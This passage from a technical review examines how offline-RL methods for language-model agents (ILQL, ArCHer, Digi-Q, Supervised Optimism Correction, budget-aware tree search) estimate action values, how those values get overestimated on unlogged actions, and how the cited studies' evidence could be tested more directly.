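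The unlogged action can still do damage when ILQL writes text. The method samples from

π(a|s) ∝ (probability under a model that imitates the log) × exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

If "Buy now" were a single token with an imitation probability of 0.02, a score of 0.9 and V = 0.6, β = 10 would raise its probability to about 0.29. To address this problem, Snell and colleagues added a loss that raises the Q-value of each logged token relative to all other tokens. They also suggest excluding improbable tokens when sampling. The loss does not account for whether an unlogged token would have succeeded, so it can also lower the Q-values of good alternatives.

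In ArCHer, Zhou and colleagues learn values for whole turns instead of tokens because rewards had to travel back through too many tokens. On one of their tasks, ILQL took more than ten days to converge, while imitating only the successful attempts took less than a day. ArCHer's target averages over actions that the current policy proposes, many of which are not in the log, so it needs scores for unlogged actions even though it takes no maximum. During online training, new attempts provide outcomes that can correct these scores, and Zhou and colleagues report needing about a hundredth as much interaction as PPO-style methods. They warn that optimizing the Q-values directly on a fixed log often leads to "severe overestimation".

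Putta and colleagues published Agent Q, a method for autonomous agents, in 2024. Bai and colleagues group it with methods that use Monte Carlo values and need many new attempts by the current policy, a requirement that Digi-Q was meant to remove.

### How Digi-Q trains and checks its values

Bai and colleagues identify two ways a Q-network built on an unsuitable vision-language model can fail. It may ignore the action and give every command on a screen nearly the same score, or its errors on unseen actions may grow through bootstrapping until training diverges. They therefore fine-tuned the vision-language model to predict whether a command would visibly change the screen, then froze it and trained only a small network on its output, containing about 1 per cent of the parameters.

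The published algorithm finishes training the values before it changes the policy, which prevents the gradual drift towards the overrated action. In the kettle example, the policy would keep clicking "Buy now" 2 per cent of the time while the values train, and the page's value would stay near 0.606.

The method takes the maximum afterwards, when it trains the policy. For each logged screen, a model that imitates the log proposes 16 commands, and the policy learns to copy the one with the highest Q-value if that value is above V. "Buy now" would appear in about 28 per cent of these sets and would always have the highest Q-value, 0.9. In the remaining sets, the best command would be adding the kettle to the basket, but its Q-value of 0.6 is just below the average, V = 0.606, so the policy would learn only to click "Buy now" on that page. Drawing candidates from an imitating model makes strange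 commands rare, but it doesn't protect against a plausible command whose value is badly overestimated.

Such cases evidently did not dominate in practice, since success on shopping tasks rose steadily as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16. With 16 candidates, the agent succeeded on 58.0 per cent of test tasks, compared with 25.0 per cent for the agent that had produced the log and 47.6 per cent for the best earlier method trained on a fixed log. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged whether each task was complete, so these figures depend on its accuracy.

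When Bai and colleagues trained the Q-network on the observed outcomes of logged attempts instead of bootstrapping, success was 20 points lower, at 37.5 per cent. They attribute this to the noise in single outcomes. Bootstrapping can also combine a good first half of one failed attempt with a good second half of another, whereas training on observed outcomes counts both attempts only as failures. Removing bootstrapping would remove one contributor to value errors, but here it also reduced success.

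Bai and colleagues checked the values more directly by hand-labelling 483 states according to whether the action made progress. They shifted the predicted advantages to an average of zero and counted how often the signs matched the labels. Digi-Q was much more accurate than a network trained end to end by bootstrapping, whose accuracy eventually fell with more training.

This test can't detect general overestimation, because shifting the average to zero removes it. The labels record a person's view of progress rather than how often the policy goes on to succeed. The states came from held-out attempts, not from a deliberate sample of unfamiliar actions. The test supports the claim that Digi-Q often recognizes useful commands, but it doesn't show that the policy succeeds 80% of the time when the predicted success rate is 0.8.

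### Values implicit in a fine-tuned model

Some value estimates need no separate network. A language model computes a number for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, interpret the logits as Q-values. If V(s) is defined as log Σ exp Q(s, a), then

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the reward comes only at the end and the next state is certain, Q(s, a) should equal V of the next prefix. The intermediate terms then cancel when beam search adds up log-probabilities, leaving the Q-value of the latest token minus V of the original problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that beam search favours tokens with inflated Q-values, especially in states that fine-tuning covered poorly. Dalal and colleagues, who cite the paper as "Luo et al.", present it as consistent with their account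 of selection bias.

Adding the same constant to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one can always choose constants that make the terms cancel. The implicit Q-value is then the total log-probability of the text so far, plus a constant. It measures the probability the model assigns to the text, not how often the policy goes on to reach a correct answer, so a wrong solution can have a high implicit value simply because the model assigns it a high probability.

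The evidence for over-optimism comes from accuracy on mathematics problems. The table shows Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy in per cent, first with greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token), then with a beam of five.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GaoKao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.3 → 58.7 | 54.6 → 8.8 | 47.3 → 33.0 |
| After fine-tuning on correct solutions | 87.3 → 54.7 | 56.0 → 41.4 | 51.9 → 28.6 |
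| Fine-tuning with the correction | 86.7 → 87.9 | 53.4 → 60.4 | 49.1 → 51.4 |

Beam search clearly harmed this model, but the largest loss came before fine-tuning, so supervised fine-tuning can't be the only cause. A smaller model, Qwen-2-1.5B, did better with beam search on all three sets before fine-tuning. Total log-probability also favours short texts, because every added token lowers the total, and this preference could produce similar losses without any inflated value.

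The correction adds a loss that raises V on the demonstrated solutions. This loss keeps increasing the logits of demonstrated tokens even when the model already gives them almost all the probability, so the model becomes more confident in that kind of text. The correction mostly brought beam search back to the level of ordinary greedy decoding after fine-tuning, with a gain of 4.4 points on MATH-500 and almost no difference on the other two sets. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the implicit values with success rates, so it is unclear whether the correction improved beam search by correcting the values. Their tasks also involved no tools.

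### Scoring relative progress

Li and colleagues' budget-aware value tree search doesn't train a value model at all. One language model both acts and, under a different prompt, judges its own progress. It answers questions that require facts from several documents, with a fixed allowance of text and searches:

1. The program picks a node in a tree of partial attempts.
2. The model searches for more information or proposes an answer.
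3. For a search, the critic prompt asks for a change between −4 and +4 to the previous score, on a scale from 1 to 10.
4. If the new score is at least 8, the program tells the model to answer from there. If the score rose but is still below 8, it tells the model to continue, and otherwise to try a different approach.

The chance of picking a node is proportional to its score raised to the power 1/r, where r is the share of the budget left. A node with a score of 8 is twice as likely to be picked as one with a score of 4 when the budget is full, and 16 times as likely when a quarter remains.

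Li and colleagues ask the critic for changes in score because, they say, language models give their own work absolute scores that are too high. But score changes can also be too high, and their errors add up. A critic that adds 2 points for every useless search raises a branch's score from 1 to 9 in four searches, past the threshold for answering. The critic's prompt also includes the previous absolute score, a description of each score level, and an instruction to be harsh. If the critic's scores are less inflated, these parts of the prompt could be the reason, rather than the use of score changes.

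With at most five searches, gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the right answer to an average of 33.8 per cent of questions across four test sets. A vote among independent attempts scored about the same, 33.4 per cent, with 20 searches. Part of the advantage at small budgets may come from a rule that forces an answer before the budget runs out, because the vote counts only finished attempts.

At the middle budget of ten searches, Li and colleagues added the components one at a time:

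| Version | Exact answers, % |
|---|---|
| Vote among independent attempts | 26.8 |
| Tree with random choice of nodes | 21.5 |
| Tree with step scores | 30.9 |
| Tree with step scores and the budget rule | 38.8 |

Adding the step scores raised accuracy by 9.4 points, which suggests that they contain useful information. But the scores also trigger the instructions to continue or change approach, so better choices between nodes may explain only part of that gain. The budget rule added another 7.9 points without changing how the critic scores a step.

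The experiments therefore show that task results improved, but they don't establish that the values did. No version used absolute scores for comparison, and none compared a node's score with how often continuations from it succeed. The accompanying proof doesn't establish that the values are better either. It assumes a path on which every step raises the score by some minimum amount, and shows that with enough budget the search will probably reach the threshold for answering. It doesn't require the answer to be correct, and the search would reach the threshold sooner if the critic overrated every step on the path.

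Returning to an earlier node works in these tests because searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia changes nothing. Li and colleagues leave environments with irreversible actions to future work.

### Error on visited and novel states

Bai and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues do not measure value error separately for states or actions that the training data cover and for new ones, so their results cannot show how much extrapolation error these agents have.

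Task failure can't replace this measurement. Bai and colleagues used the same trained critic with three ways of improving the policy. Copying the best of 16 commands led to 58.0 per cent success, an ordinary policy gradient to 37.5 per cent, and a cautious method that reweights logged actions to 19.4 per cent, a lower rate than that of the agent that had produced the log. The policy-gradient agent had moved furthest from the logged behaviour, so it may have pursued commands that the critic overrated, but Bai and colleagues suspect that commands with negative advantages made its updates unstable. Success rates alone can't settle which explanation is right.

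A direct test needs an environment that a program can restore to a saved state, such as a phone emulator connected to saved copies of websites. On each of 200 held-out screens, the program would try one logged command, one randomly chosen unlogged command and the unlogged command with the highest score. After each command, the policy whose value the network estimates would attempt the rest of the task eight times. Sampling noise would add a standard error of at most 0.0125 to the measured error of each kind of command, averaged over the screens.

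If the value model's error were larger on random unlogged commands than on logged ones with similar success rates, that would suggest extrapolation error. If the model overrated only the highest-scoring unlogged commands, selection would be the main problem. Running the same test on a live shop would require placing thousands of real orders.
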